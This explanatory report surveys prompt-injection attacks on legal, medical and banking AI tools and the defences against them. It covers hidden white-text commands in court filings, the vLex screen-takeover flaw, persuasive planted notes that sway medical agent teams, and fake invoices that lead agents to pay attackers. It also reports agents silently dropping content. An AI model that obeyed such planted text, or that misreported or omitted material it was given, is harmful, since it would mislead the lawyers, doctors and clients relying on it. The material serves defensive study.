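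Attackers can also hide commands in legal language. The security firm Pangea tested this with an attack called LegalPwn, which placed instructions inside passages that resembled copyright notices, terms of service and confidentiality clauses. The attack succeeded against several models. Its effects included models bypassing their safety rules and misjudging malicious code, according to TechTalks' *New prompt injection attack weaponizes fine print to bypass safety* (2025).

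Pangea tested whether official-sounding language could mislead general-purpose models from mid-2025 or earlier, so its results cannot show how often a current contract tool would miss a clause. They do suggest that contracts are difficult to screen for injections. Real agreements are full of sentences that order the recipient to do something or forbid disclosure, so an injection in the same style would not stand out to a filter or to a lawyer skimming the page.

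There are few public reports of prompt injection in real contracts. Most documented cases of hidden instructions in legal work come from court filings, which outsiders can often inspect. Contracts are usually private, and a company that found an injection in one might prefer to use the discovery in the negotiation rather than report it publicly.

### Disclosure of documents

In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over relevant documents, including ones that hurt its own case. This is called disclosure in England and discovery in the United States. A large case can involve hundreds of thousands of documents, so firms use software to decide which ones a lawyer should read.

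An injection here could cause more damage than one in a contract, because lawyers may never open a damaging e-mail if planted text leads the model to mark it as irrelevant.

The side receiving the documents could also be the attacker. Before a company hands over its files, it may use a model to find and withhold the privileged ones. Those files include e-mails that the opponent sent months earlier. A line planted in such an e-mail could lead the model to classify the whole thread as not privileged, including legal advice that someone added when forwarding it. The company would then give that advice to the opponent.

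Planting text in evidence is risky for the attacker. A party that alters a document after the dispute begins is tampering with evidence, and the other side may hold an unaltered copy. Comparing copies would not reveal text that was in the document when its author first sent it, but the author would have had to foresee the dispute.

These examples are inferred from how the tools work, and, as with contracts, few real cases are publicly documented. Some law firms already think the risk is worth checking for. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* advises litigators to inspect discovery materials, as well as filings, for invisible text.

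### The flaw in vLex's research assistant

The best-documented attack on a legal tool concerns Vincent AI, the research assistant of the legal publisher vLex. PromptArmor, a Californian start-up, found the flaw in December 2025 and describes it in *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*. The company sells law firms risk reports on AI products (Artificial Lawyer, *PromptArmor To Protect Lawyers From GenAI Vendor Security Risks*, 2025), so it gains from publicity about such flaws.

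In the demonstration, a lawyer finds a study of case law online and uploads it to Vincent. The attacker has added a made-up witness quotation containing web page code to the study in white text. When the lawyer asks for a list of the direct quotations in the document, Vincent copies them all, including the false one. The lawyer's browser then runs the code as if it were part of the vLex site and covers the screen with a fake login page. Anything the lawyer types there goes to the attacker.

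Vincent did what the lawyer asked. The planted text contained no command to the model, so training the model to resist planted commands would not have prevented the attack. The more basic fault was that the website ran code from the model's answer instead of displaying it as plain text.

PromptArmor also got the browser to run other code, which exposed the cookies that keep a user logged in. An attacker with those cookies could have acted as the lawyer within vLex and read client data stored there. Because vLex saved the conversations, the code could run again each time the lawyer reopened one. The researchers did not find a way to run code on vLex's servers or directly access other customers' data. vLex fixed the reported flaws before PromptArmor published them.

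PromptArmor recommends that firms using vLex ban uploads from unverified internet sources and limit who can see collections that contain untrusted documents. A firm can apply the ban to a study found online, but not to its opponent's evidence, which it has to read.

### Hidden instructions in court filings

Real attempts have appeared in court filings, most of them in Brazil. On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers who had hidden white text in a worker's claim against an employer. In that text, they instructed any AI that processed the claim to contest it only superficially and leave the attached documents unchallenged. Contesting a claim is the defendant's job, so the wording best fits a tool used by the employer's lawyer. But the court found that the lawyers meant to influence any AI that the other side or the court might use, according to Zeller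 in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*.

The employer never filed a defence, so the hidden text could not have weakened one. The court held that the attempt alone deserved punishment and set the fine at 10% of the sum in dispute, about R$84,250 ($16,000).

Accounts differ on how the text was found. Zeller, citing the Brazilian news site G1, writes that Galileu, an AI tool used in Brazil's labour courts, raised an alert and blocked the suspicious passage. Sagin writes that the court noticed irregularities while examining the document, and doubts that most Brazilian court systems filter out hidden text. The case is an example of successful automatic screening only if Galileu caught the passage.

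More cases followed within months:

- In June, a judge in the state of Paraíba imposed fines totalling R$32,800 on a lawyer, as reported in PB Agora's *Advogado é multado por uso de comandos ocultos de IA em petição* (2026).
- In July, a labour court in Bahia penalised a lawyer after Galileu detected a hidden instruction, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026).
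- Also in July, the Paraíba bar suspended two lawyers while it investigated suspected hidden commands, as reported in PB Agora's *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA* (2026).
- In September, two Supreme Court justices voted to fine a lawyer R$3,242 in the first case that the court had detected. The lawyer had admitted hiding the text. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, found that it ran to more than 400 words and consisted of arguments for the lawyer's side and the outcome it wanted.
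- On 1 October, Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, reported that one of those justices had fined another lawyer R$5,000.

The Connecticut case of *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group* is probably the first case of prompt injection in an American court. In July 2026 a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion with instructions in tiny white text for any AI model to agree with him. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the court noticed unusual white space in the documents. The plaintiff called the hidden text an "audit" of the court's systems and hid more, including jokes, in his next filings. Judge Walter Spader Jr. took away his right to file electronically.

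The Connecticut courts do not use AI to process filings, so no court AI system could have followed the instructions in the text. But the defendant's lawyers received the same filings, and Spader warned that "any incoming document becomes a potential vector to corrupt output".

These cases show that litigants and lawyers are trying the attack. They provide little evidence of how often it works, because courts can punish only the attempts that someone notices. If a tool followed a hidden instruction, the lawyer using it would see only a weaker summary or draft, and might attribute that to the tool's ordinary limits.

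Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, compare the Connecticut, Parauapebas and vLex cases. They argue that the danger depends on whether anything inspects a document before the model reads it and on what the tool can do with the model's output, so they rank the vLex flaw as by far the most serious. Their ranking is right for the three incidents as they happened, but it would be a poor guide to legal tools in general, because a tool that can only write summaries could still cause a client to lose a case by leaving out the decisive exhibit.

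### How the two sectors compare

The typical attacker of a bank's customers is a stranger who wants money from any of them. This attacker can try thousands of accounts and profit even if nearly all the attempts fail. In a lawsuit or a contract negotiation, the likely attacker is the other side, which has one target and knows a good deal about the case. The opponent is also easy to identify. Lawyers who sign a filing with hidden instructions risk a fine or suspension, and the hidden text stays in the court's files. Brazil's national repository held about 3.6 billion court documents as plain text in 2023, Sagin notes, so an audit could find an injection years later. The risk of punishment won't deter a stranger who leaves a poisoned study online for any lawyer to download.

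In banking, customers may lose money and login details, and the bank may lose some of their trust. A legal client may lose a claim, a contractual right or the confidentiality of legal advice, and money may be only part of the loss.

Financial harm is usually easier to repair than legal harm. A bank may be unable to recover a payment sent to a criminal, especially one in cryptocurrency, but it can refund the customer. A lawyer who discovers a missed exhibit before the trial can still use it. After a judgment or settlement, reopening the case is difficult, and a client who has signed a contract is usually bound by a clause that the tool failed to report. If privileged advice has leaked, a court can order the opponent to return the documents and not use them, but the opponent's lawyers will still know the advice.

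## Screening text for injected instructions

Nobody can undo a leak of privileged advice, so operators try to catch injected text before the main model acts on it. They can screen the model's input or its answer with a small classifier, a second large model acting as a judge, or software that removes or rewrites suspect passages. None of these changes the main model, so a hospital or law firm can add them to a model it rents from another company.

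### Classifiers and thresholds

A classifier is a small model that learns from labelled examples to tell attacks from ordinary text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, while the models it protects may have hundreds of billions. Screening a referral letter takes three steps:

1. The software cuts the letter into pieces, because small classifiers can read only a limited length at once, often 512 tokens (fewer than 400 words).
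2. The classifier gives each piece a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the piece is to be an attack.
3. The software compares each score with a threshold that the operator has chosen. If a piece scores higher, the software blocks the letter, removes the piece or sends it to a person.

A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, measured both for Prompt Guard 2 on 480 artificial questions to a programming tutor. In 369 of them, a student tried to trick the tutor, usually into giving a full solution. The other 111 were harmless.

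| Threshold | Attacks missed | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.03 | 38.5% | 3.6% |
| 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 56.1% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 65.3% | 0% |

Even at the lowest threshold, the classifier missed more than a third of the attacks. It scored them below 0.01, or almost certainly harmless, so adjusting the threshold could not have helped much. Meta did not build Prompt Guard 2 to recognise students trying to get answers, so a hospital might see fewer misses. The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because 3.6% is only four of the 111 questions.

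Maiorano's own filter uses fixed patterns, such as typical attack phrases, and some checks on structure. It raised no false alarms but missed 46.3% of the attacks. The miss rate was much higher in Portuguese (73.5%) than in English (25.1%), so a Brazilian court that buys a filter tested in English should test it again in Portuguese.

An attack that a filter misses may still fail later. Maiorano sent the 171 attacks that his filter had missed to a tutor running on GPT-4.1. The provider's own filter stopped 71, and the tutor gave no solution in response to the other 100.

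A classifier that reads one message at a time can also miss an attack spread over several messages that each look innocent. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a product of the security company Highflame that keeps a numerical summary of the conversation and updates it with each new message. The usual alternative is for a much larger model to reread the whole conversation every time, which gets slower as the conversation grows. On 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations, DeepContext scored 0.84 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, compared with 0.67 for Prompt Guard 2.

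*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, called AdvGuard. It first scores each message with a classifier. It then links each message to the most similar earlier one, and a second model checks for the pattern of links that forms when someone keeps rewording the same request. In tests on three sets of conversations, the classifier alone caught 69% of attacks, and the full system caught all of them.

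Both systems screen what a user types. AdvGuard checks only for attempts to extract the system prompt, and its design excludes attacks that arrive through documents. The two systems could help a bank block attacks typed by a customer, but they do little to stop instructions planted in a letter that the model reads.

### Large models as judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions for spotting attacks. The software sends it the suspect text, and the judge returns a verdict the software can read, such as "safe" or "injection". Because a judge can take meaning into account, it has a better chance than a classifier of catching attacks worded in ways the classifier wasn't trained on. But the judge reads the same untrusted text as the main model, so an attacker can try to target it with injected instructions too.

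*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) presents a judge that compares tasks. The judge first summarizes the operator's intended task in a few words, such as "manage e-mail". It then lists the tasks requested in the incoming text and marks each as related or unrelated to the operator's task. An unrelated task, such as sending out a password, counts as an injection, however the attacker phrases it.

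On its developers' own benchmark, which includes attacks that mix several tasks, this judge missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks. With the small model GPT-4.1-mini, it also flagged 14.5% of harmless inputs, mostly because it mistook task-like sentences in the data for injections. With GPT-5-mini, which summarises more reliably, false alarms fell below 0.1%. An older detector, DataSentinel, made no errors on its developers' benchmark but missed two-thirds of the attacks on the new one. A supplier's test results may therefore show little about how well its detector handles attacks that the supplier did not think of.

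This definition does not cover a forged guideline, which contains no instruction to do a new task, only false information for the task the doctor requested.

A judge can also inspect the answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection*, using answers that a model had given after reading made-up evidence. GPT-4o and Llama Guard 4, used as judges without special preparation, missed nearly half or more of the manipulated answers. The open model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, given a policy written for this attack, flagged 80.5% of them and 1.4% of clean answers. The researchers knew the attack when they wrote the policy, so an operator facing an unknown attacker should expect a lower detection rate.

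### Removing and rewriting passages

Blocking a whole letter because of one malicious sentence also blocks its useful content, so some systems remove only that sentence. They usually need a classifier or a judge model to find the attack first. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) avoids this step by keeping the passages that help answer the user's question and discarding the rest, whether or not it looks malicious.

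Their software splits the retrieved text into passages of at least 50 characters and turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for the selection of passages with the highest value of

−½ log(1 − s²) − 0.4V

Here s is the similarity between the question and the average of the selected passages, and V measures how widely those passages scatter around their average. The first term rewards relevance. The second penalises a passage that has little to do with the others, which is usually true of a planted command. Testing every possible selection would take too long, so the software gives each passage a weight, improves the weights in 20 small steps and keeps the five highest-weighted passages from a short text or the top 40 from a long one.

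On texts averaging 4,032 words, Llama 3.1 70B carried out the planted instruction in 75.5% of cases without a defence and in 0.4% with the MINE defence. On clean short texts, MINE lowered the share of correct answers only from 92.5% to 92.2%. An attacker who knew the method wrote injections on the same topic as the document and placed them at both ends. These injections succeeded in 4.8% of short texts and 23.2% of long ones.

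This method suits questions that can be answered from a few passages, such as what a patient's last potassium result was. It works poorly for requests to summarise the whole record or list every unusual clause, because every passage is then relevant. It also offers little protection against a forged guideline, which is written to be relevant. Tables are also difficult because the software splits text at the ends of sentences.

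Rewriting the text keeps its content but changes its wording, in the hope that any injected command gets lost. This gave only partial protection in MPIB, the medical benchmark, and it can distort the user's question. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences against jailbreaks, including one in which the model paraphrases each request before answering it. On Llama 3.1 8B, paraphrasing cut accuracy on health exam questions from 53% to 12%. The share of unsafe requests the model accepted also rose, from 7.5% to 31.5%. The paraphrase often kept the harmful intent but lost the wording that would have triggered a refusal.

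### How long the checks take

Researchers have timed these methods on different machines and texts, so only the large differences in this table mean much.

| Check | Source | Measured time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns | Maiorano | 2.5 ms on average | Short questions |
| DeepContext | Albrethsen and colleagues | Under 20 ms | One message at a time, on an Nvidia T4 chip |
| AdvGuard | Nayan and colleagues | 33 ms on average, 55 ms at the 95th percentile, 99 ms at the 99th | Sequence length of 512 tokens |
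| Prompt Guard 2 | Maiorano | 74 ms on average, 86 ms at the 95th percentile | Short questions |
| Judge, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Yang and colleagues | About 0.45 s | One answer of up to 500 tokens, on an Nvidia A100 chip |
| Judge, GPT-4.1 | Maiorano | 1.5 s on average, 4.7 s at the 95th percentile | Short questions, cloud service |
| Judge, GPT-4.1-mini | Wang and colleagues | 1.6 to 1.8 s | Cloud service |
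| Judge, GPT-5-mini | Wang and colleagues | 13.2 to 13.6 s | Cloud service |
| MINE, including the main model's answer | Phan and colleagues | 0.5 s for short texts, 0.8 s for long ones | Llama 3.1 70B on four Nvidia H100 chips, no attack |

A classifier takes tens of milliseconds, which a user will not notice. A judge takes about half a second on the operator's own hardware and usually more than a second through a cloud service. Much of the cloud delay occurs even when the model has nothing to judge. When Wang and colleagues sent GPT-4.1-mini a trivial question, the reply took 1.54 seconds, and their check took only about a quarter of a second longer. With GPT-5-mini, the trivial question took 5.6 seconds and the check about eight seconds longer. The larger judge has a lower false positive rate, but few people at a screen would accept the wait.

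The extra time can make screening more accurate. In Maiorano's study, the judge built with Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails software let none of the 369 attacks through but flagged 16.2% of the harmless questions. On a more permissive setting, which took about 0.2 seconds longer, it missed 2.4% of attacks and flagged no harmless questions. Prompt Guard 2 missed 65.3% of attacks on its most permissive setting. The judge cost $12.50 per 1,000 questions on its standard setting.

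Removing text can save time because the main model then has less to process. On long documents, requests took 0.78 seconds with MINE and 1.13 seconds with a defence that leaves the document intact and repeats the question after it. Another method, which runs a trained detector over the whole text and removes what it finds, took 2.06 seconds.

Some operators might run a fast classifier on every text and send only the flagged ones to a judge. Most requests would then avoid the longer wait. The judge could clear many false alarms, but attacks the classifier missed would never reach it.

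### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hospital's system receives 10,000 requests, one of which is an attack. The screening model detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. On average, it will raise about 100 false alarms and catch 0.9 attacks, which is about 111 false alarms for each attack caught. If checking an alarm takes two minutes, staff will spend more than three hours on harmless requests for each attack they find, and they may well start approving flagged requests without reading them.

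Catching more attacks hardly lowers the number of false alarms per attack caught. A screening model that caught every attack would still raise 100 false alarms for each one. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would reduce the number to 11. That rate also has to apply to whole documents. If the software splits a long letter into 20 pieces and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of pieces at random, it will flag 18% of harmless letters of that length.

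Small tests cannot establish a rate this low. Maiorano's filter flagged none of 111 harmless questions, but he calculates that its true false positive rate could be as high as 2.7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a supplier would have to run about 30,000 harmless documents through the filter without any alarms. Attacks also made up 77% of Maiorano's questions and about a fifth of the conversations in the DeepContext test. Any measure that depends on the share of alarms that were correct, including F1, is therefore much higher in these tests than it would be in a hospital where attacks are rare.

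How well a defence appears to perform can depend on which harmless texts are used to test it. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. On Llama 3.1 8B, it left accuracy on health and law exam questions unchanged but raised refusals of ordinary requests from real users from 1.6% to 43%. With Llama Guard, which inspects the model's answers, refusals of ordinary requests rose only to 2.8%, but accuracy fell from 53% to 15% in health and from 31% to 9% in law. Accuracy in mathematics stayed at 48%.

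Medical text may be especially prone to false alarms because it is full of alarming words. Gemma 2 9B refused 6.4% of safe questions containing such words, but 53.2% once it had a defence that makes the model reflect on the safety of each request. Another defence, SmoothLLM, runs several altered copies of each request and increased both response time and energy use by more than 400% on Llama 3.1 8B. These are jailbreak defences on fairly small models, so the numbers do not carry over directly to prompt injection. They are still a good reason to test any screen on the hospital's own letters or the firm's own contracts before switching it on.

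### A note that poses as expert consensus

Bunq's filters missed an injection that read like ordinary transaction data. In *The Model Knows Better*, published in October 2026, researchers at George Mason University found that an attack can be even harder to spot in a clinical note. They studied medical systems in which several agents discuss a case, and first asked whether the agents would catch each other's mistakes.

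The researchers tested two multi-agent systems. MDAgents classifies each case by complexity and assigns it to one clinician agent or a team. MedAgents recruits several specialist agents that discuss the case until they agree. The researchers ran MDAgents on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.3 70B, and MedAgents on Qwen, and compared them with a single model. The main test used 591 medical exam questions. Each attack added a passage to the end of the patient's record in favour of a randomly chosen wrong answer. Two of the eight attacks used an instruction, and six used persuasion, such as an invented study or a specialist's opinion. An attack counted as successful if the system answered correctly without it but switched to the attacker's answer when it was added.

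Discussion among agents did not reliably protect against the attacks. On Qwen, the attacks succeeded in 28.7% of cases against the single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. On Llama, they succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%).

A group can outvote a member's mistake only if the others don't make the same one. Here every agent reads the same record, so they all see the planted passage. In MDAgents on Llama, most of the team agreed on a wrong answer for about one in five records without an attack and almost two-thirds with one. Under attack, that wrong answer was nearly always the attacker's. Adding more agents would not help unless some of them worked from information the attacker had not tampered with.

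The researchers then tried seven existing defences. This table shows the attack success rates for MDAgents on Qwen with six of them and, in the last row, with the researchers' own method. PromptArmor here is a research method, not the start-up that tested vLex.

| Defence | Direct command | "Expert consensus" note | All eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 38.3% | 26.8% |
| Warning in the prompt | 36.9% | 30.7% | 18.7% |
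| Task repeated after the record | 54.7% | 40.0% | 25.7% |
| Markers around the record | 48.1% | 45.6% | 27.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (classifier) | 0.0% | 38.3% | 18.7% |
| DataSentinel (trained detector) | 15.0% | 38.3% | 18.3% |
| PromptArmor (judge that removes text) | 1.9% | 32.4% | 15.0% |
| Check against the patient's findings | 9.1% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

The seventh defence, Meta-SecAlign, is a version of Llama that its developers trained to resist injections. With MDAgents, it lowered the attacks' overall success rate only from 60.9% to 54.7%, and accuracy without an attack fell from 81.4% to 61.9%.

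Prompt Guard 2 stopped every direct command but none of the planted notes that cited expert consensus. A classifier trained on commands has nothing to detect in these notes, which only report that a specialist team has reviewed the case and recommends a certain treatment, as real notes do every day. In one case, the record described a newborn exposed to HIV who needed preventive medicine, but MDAgents recommended reassurance instead after a planted note cited expert consensus.

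### Checking judgments against findings

The same models could recognise the planted text as unsound. When the researchers took the records in which a system had followed an injection and asked the model separately whether the patient's findings supported the passage, it rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of them. Their alternative defence builds on this result and runs after the system has given its first answer:

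1. A small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding or a judgment. Findings are symptoms, medical history, examination results and test results. Judgments are diagnoses, recommendations and instructions.
2. A larger model looks for a judgment that supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If there is none, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model tests every judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge. It does not see the system's answer, and its instructions are to ignore who is supposed to have made the judgment.
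4. The software deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again.

In the newborn's case, the screening accepted the judgment that a detectable viral load means high risk and rejected the consensus note. MDAgents then recommended the right medicine. The separation in the first step matters because, without it, a planted note can be used as evidence that the note itself is true. When the researchers left that step out, the consensus attack succeeded in 33% to 40% of cases instead of 10%.

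Across all the systems, the check lowered attack success on the exam questions to between 4% and 7%, while accuracy without an attack changed by less than one percentage point. The check was less effective on MPIB's poisoned documents, where it cut the rate of harmful answers by MDAgents running on Qwen from 26.5% to 14.1%. An attacker who could see the system's answer and rewrite the passage up to five times succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the check. Prompt Guard 2 did better than the check against direct commands, so a hospital might reasonably use both.

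The check can also delete good advice. Adding a true note that pointed to the right answer raised the accuracy of MDAgents on Qwen from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the check in place. On the hardest questions, a true note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, and the check cut that to 52%. The checking model keeps a judgment only if it can confirm it, so it is most likely to discard a specialist's opinion that relies on knowledge the model lacks, which is when a doctor most needs that opinion. Showing the doctor the rejected note with a warning would be safer than deleting it.

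An attacker can still falsify a finding, such as a potassium level, because the check accepts findings as true. The hospital would have to confirm that value with the laboratory system. The tests also used exam questions, which are much shorter and tidier than real records.

The check uses about 8,000 tokens per record and costs about $2 per 1,000 records. The researchers did not report the delay in seconds. A wait of a second or more seems likely, because the larger model may have to run twice in sequence and the system sometimes has to answer again.

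Law firms could use the same idea to catch a false claim, planted in a contract, that a liability clause is standard wording. Software could compare the clause with the firm's own template and ignore the contract's description of itself.

### Content that disappears without notice

A screen that deletes text can at least log what it deletes, whereas a main model trained to resist injections may drop text without leaving a record.

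*SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences on 574 planted instructions that Llama 3.1 8B had obeyed when undefended. SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that do not follow planted instructions, and Defensive Tokens adds a few specially chosen tokens to the input. On the full benchmark, both kept the model from obeying in at least 98% of cases, so a buyer comparing attack success rates would see almost no difference. But with SecAlign the model treated 54% of the 574 instructions as ordinary text and dropped 37%, compared with 27% and 60% with Defensive Tokens.

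Commercial models without added defences also dropped content. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the injected instructions in 85.2% of cases and preserved 67.7% of the planted content, while GPT-5.4 resisted in 74.0% of cases and preserved 83.2%. In 252 scenarios with agents, the agents resisted 94% to 100% of the time but preserved only 32% to 73% of the content.

Giving models more time to reason made them more resistant to injected instructions, but it did not make their answers more complete. Across seven commercial models, the highest reasoning setting raised average resistance from 70.5% to 83.1%, while preservation fell from 82.5% to 81.6%.

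In a medical chart or a contract, the lost sentence could be a genuine instruction, such as to stop a blood thinner five days before an operation or to report defects within 30 days. The summary would still read smoothly, so the doctor or lawyer would have no reason to look for it. The SecFid percentages come from planted instructions, many of which don't fit the surrounding text, so a model would probably drop fewer genuine ones. Each hospital or firm would have to measure how many fewer, for example by adding harmless instructions typical of its own documents to sample files and counting how many reach the summary.

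Dropping suspicious text is sometimes the right choice. The University of Illinois researchers contrast a translation service, which should keep a suspicious sentence, with an agent that moves money, which may do better to ignore it. Summarizing a chart or reviewing a contract is more like translation. Software can also check a contract review for completeness without a language model, by numbering the clauses and rejecting any review that does not account for every number.

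Better training may reduce the conflict. Hermon and colleagues further trained the SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B to prefer answers that treated planted text as data over answers that dropped it, and to prefer both over answers that obeyed it. On 273 editing tasks of a kind not used in training, the share of content preserved rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, while resistance stayed above 99%. The model still lost about a sixth of the content that the task needed, and they have shown this result for only one small model.

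## Checking and restricting what an agent does

Even a good screen can let a well-written injection through. In a test from *AutoDojo* (2026), the screening model PIGuard removed almost all of a crude injection but passed on a fake bill unchanged. The agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. Operators therefore need defences that still work after the main model has read the attacker's text. Some set limits on the agent before it starts, and others check its actions as it works.

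Suppose a hospital's accounts office has an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. Someone who sends a fake invoice, or alters a real one, could plant:

- a command to e-mail the hospital's supplier list to an outsider
- a command to pay the attacker's account instead of the supplier's
- the attacker's account number, given as a plain fact with no command
- a false statement, such as that the hospital has agreed to a price rise, for the assistant to repeat in its summary

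*GreyZone* (2026) tested an attack of this kind on a banking assistant made up of several agents. A note in an invoice from one company led the assistant to choose a different payee. The system prompt required confirmation, so the assistant asked the user to confirm a payment to the wrong payee. The payment would then go through unless the user noticed the error.

### Permissions fixed in advance

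An operator that follows the principle of least privilege gives a system only the data and permissions it needs for its task. The invoice assistant needs to read one mailbox, look up suppliers and draft payments. It doesn't need to send e-mail, edit the supplier register or release money. If it has no tool for sending e-mail, an injected command to e-mail the supplier list will fail, however persuasive it is. If the payment software accepts only accounts already in the register, it will reject the attacker's account number, whether the number arrives in a command or as a plain fact. But if a clerk has already added the attacker's account to the register after receiving a forged letter, the payment will go through.

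Ordinary software must enforce these limits, because an injected instruction can make a model ignore a rule in its prompt. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) gave each agent in a group access tokens for its own role only, and a gateway outside the models enforced them. In their tests, this stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. They count the added running time as zero because administrators set the permissions before the system starts. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) tested a more detailed rule check on each request. It took about 15 milliseconds, and they give 500 to 2,000 milliseconds as the time for a typical model call.

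Before installing an agent, a buyer also needs to know what it can do. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes "behavior certificates", files in which developers declare the tools and data that an agent may use. Software then enforces the declaration, for example by allowing an agent to read certain files but not change them.

With fixed permissions, the assistant can't handle anything the operator did not foresee. It can't pay a new supplier, follow a genuine change of bank details or write to a supplier about a missing order number. A list of permitted tools that is too short can make an agent nearly useless. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a tool allowlist on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. With GPT-4o, the allowlist cut the average attack success rate from 26.2% to 5.6%, and the share of harmless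 tasks completed fell only from 78.4% to 72.2%. With Qwen3-Max, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed just 6.2% of harmless tasks, down from 85.6%.

Permissions don't stop attacks that use only permitted actions. For example, an injection can make an assistant that is allowed to pay any registered supplier pay the wrong one. In Paul and Nandy's tests, role permissions alone lowered the success rate of injections in tool outputs only from 43% to 34%.

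### Keeping the invoice away from the agent

An operator can also restrict what the agent reads. Bunq and Blue41 discussed passing fewer transaction fields to the bank's assistant, and an invoice assistant could likewise do without the free-text notes on most invoices. Ma and Schmid's system, SecureClaw, goes further and keeps the whole original away from the agent:

1. A gateway stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary, such as the supplier, the amount and the due date.
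2. The agent plans with the summary. It can pass the reference number on but cannot use it to open the invoice.
3. When the agent proposes an action, the gateway adds details the agent cannot change, such as who the user is. A policy engine then approves or refuses that exact request.
4. A separate program, the only one able to carry out the action, checks that the request still matches the approval. If anyone has changed the recipient in the meantime, it refuses.

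Fixed rules, rather than a language model, produce the summary. They shorten each text field to 512 characters and replace account numbers and e-mail addresses with codes. A short injection could still fit, so an operator would do better to leave free text out of the summary.

With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, SecureClaw cut successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.6% (4 of 629). The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. All four successful attacks used actions that the policy allowed, and three of them directed the action at the wrong person or account. Requiring a request to match its approval exactly does not prevent such an attack if the policy approves the wrong payee.

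### How CaMeL separates reading from acting

The invoice assistant has to get the amount from somewhere, and usually the invoice is the only source. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed using two models, one that plans and acts without seeing untrusted text and one that reads the text but has no tools. Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and addressed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. For the invoice assistant, the steps would be:

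1. A clerk asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice from a supplier, Northfield. The planning model sees this request and a description of the tools, but never the invoice. It writes the whole plan as a short program:

```
invoice = get_latest_invoice("Northfield")
amount  = ask_reader("Find the total due", invoice)
account = ask_reader("Find the bank account", invoice)
prepare_payment(account, amount)
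```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and fetches the invoice.
3. At each "ask_reader" line, the interpreter gives the invoice to the reading model, which has no tools and must return a value of a set type, such as an amount of money.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. The account number came from the invoice, so it inherits the invoice's "untrusted" label.
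5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the operator's policy. If payments may go only to accounts from a trusted source, it refuses this one or asks the clerk.

CaMeL's labels fix a weakness in the two-model design. In that design, an injection could not add a step, but it could make the reading model return the attacker's account number, and the planned payment would then go to the attacker. CaMeL's policy catches the number because of where it came from, even if it looks normal. A better plan would take the account number from the hospital's own register and only the amount from the invoice.

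CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan and that the policy controls which values each step may use. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states the second guarantee formally: changing data labelled as untrusted cannot affect any value that tests as trusted. This guarantee depends on correct labels and a sensible policy but, unlike a screening model's detection rate, not on how cleverly the attacker writes.

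The design can also protect privacy. Willison points out that the company supplying the planning model never sees the documents. The reading model can be small enough to run on the user's own machine, so a hospital could use a powerful outside model for planning without sending it patients' records.

### What CaMeL costs and what gets past it

An ordinary agent reads a document and then decides what to do, but CaMeL's planning model has to decide before the document is read. It can't carry out a request such as "follow the instructions in the letter from Northfield", because the steps are in the untrusted letter. It also has to know the format of each tool's result in advance, since it writes the code that handles the result without seeing the result itself.

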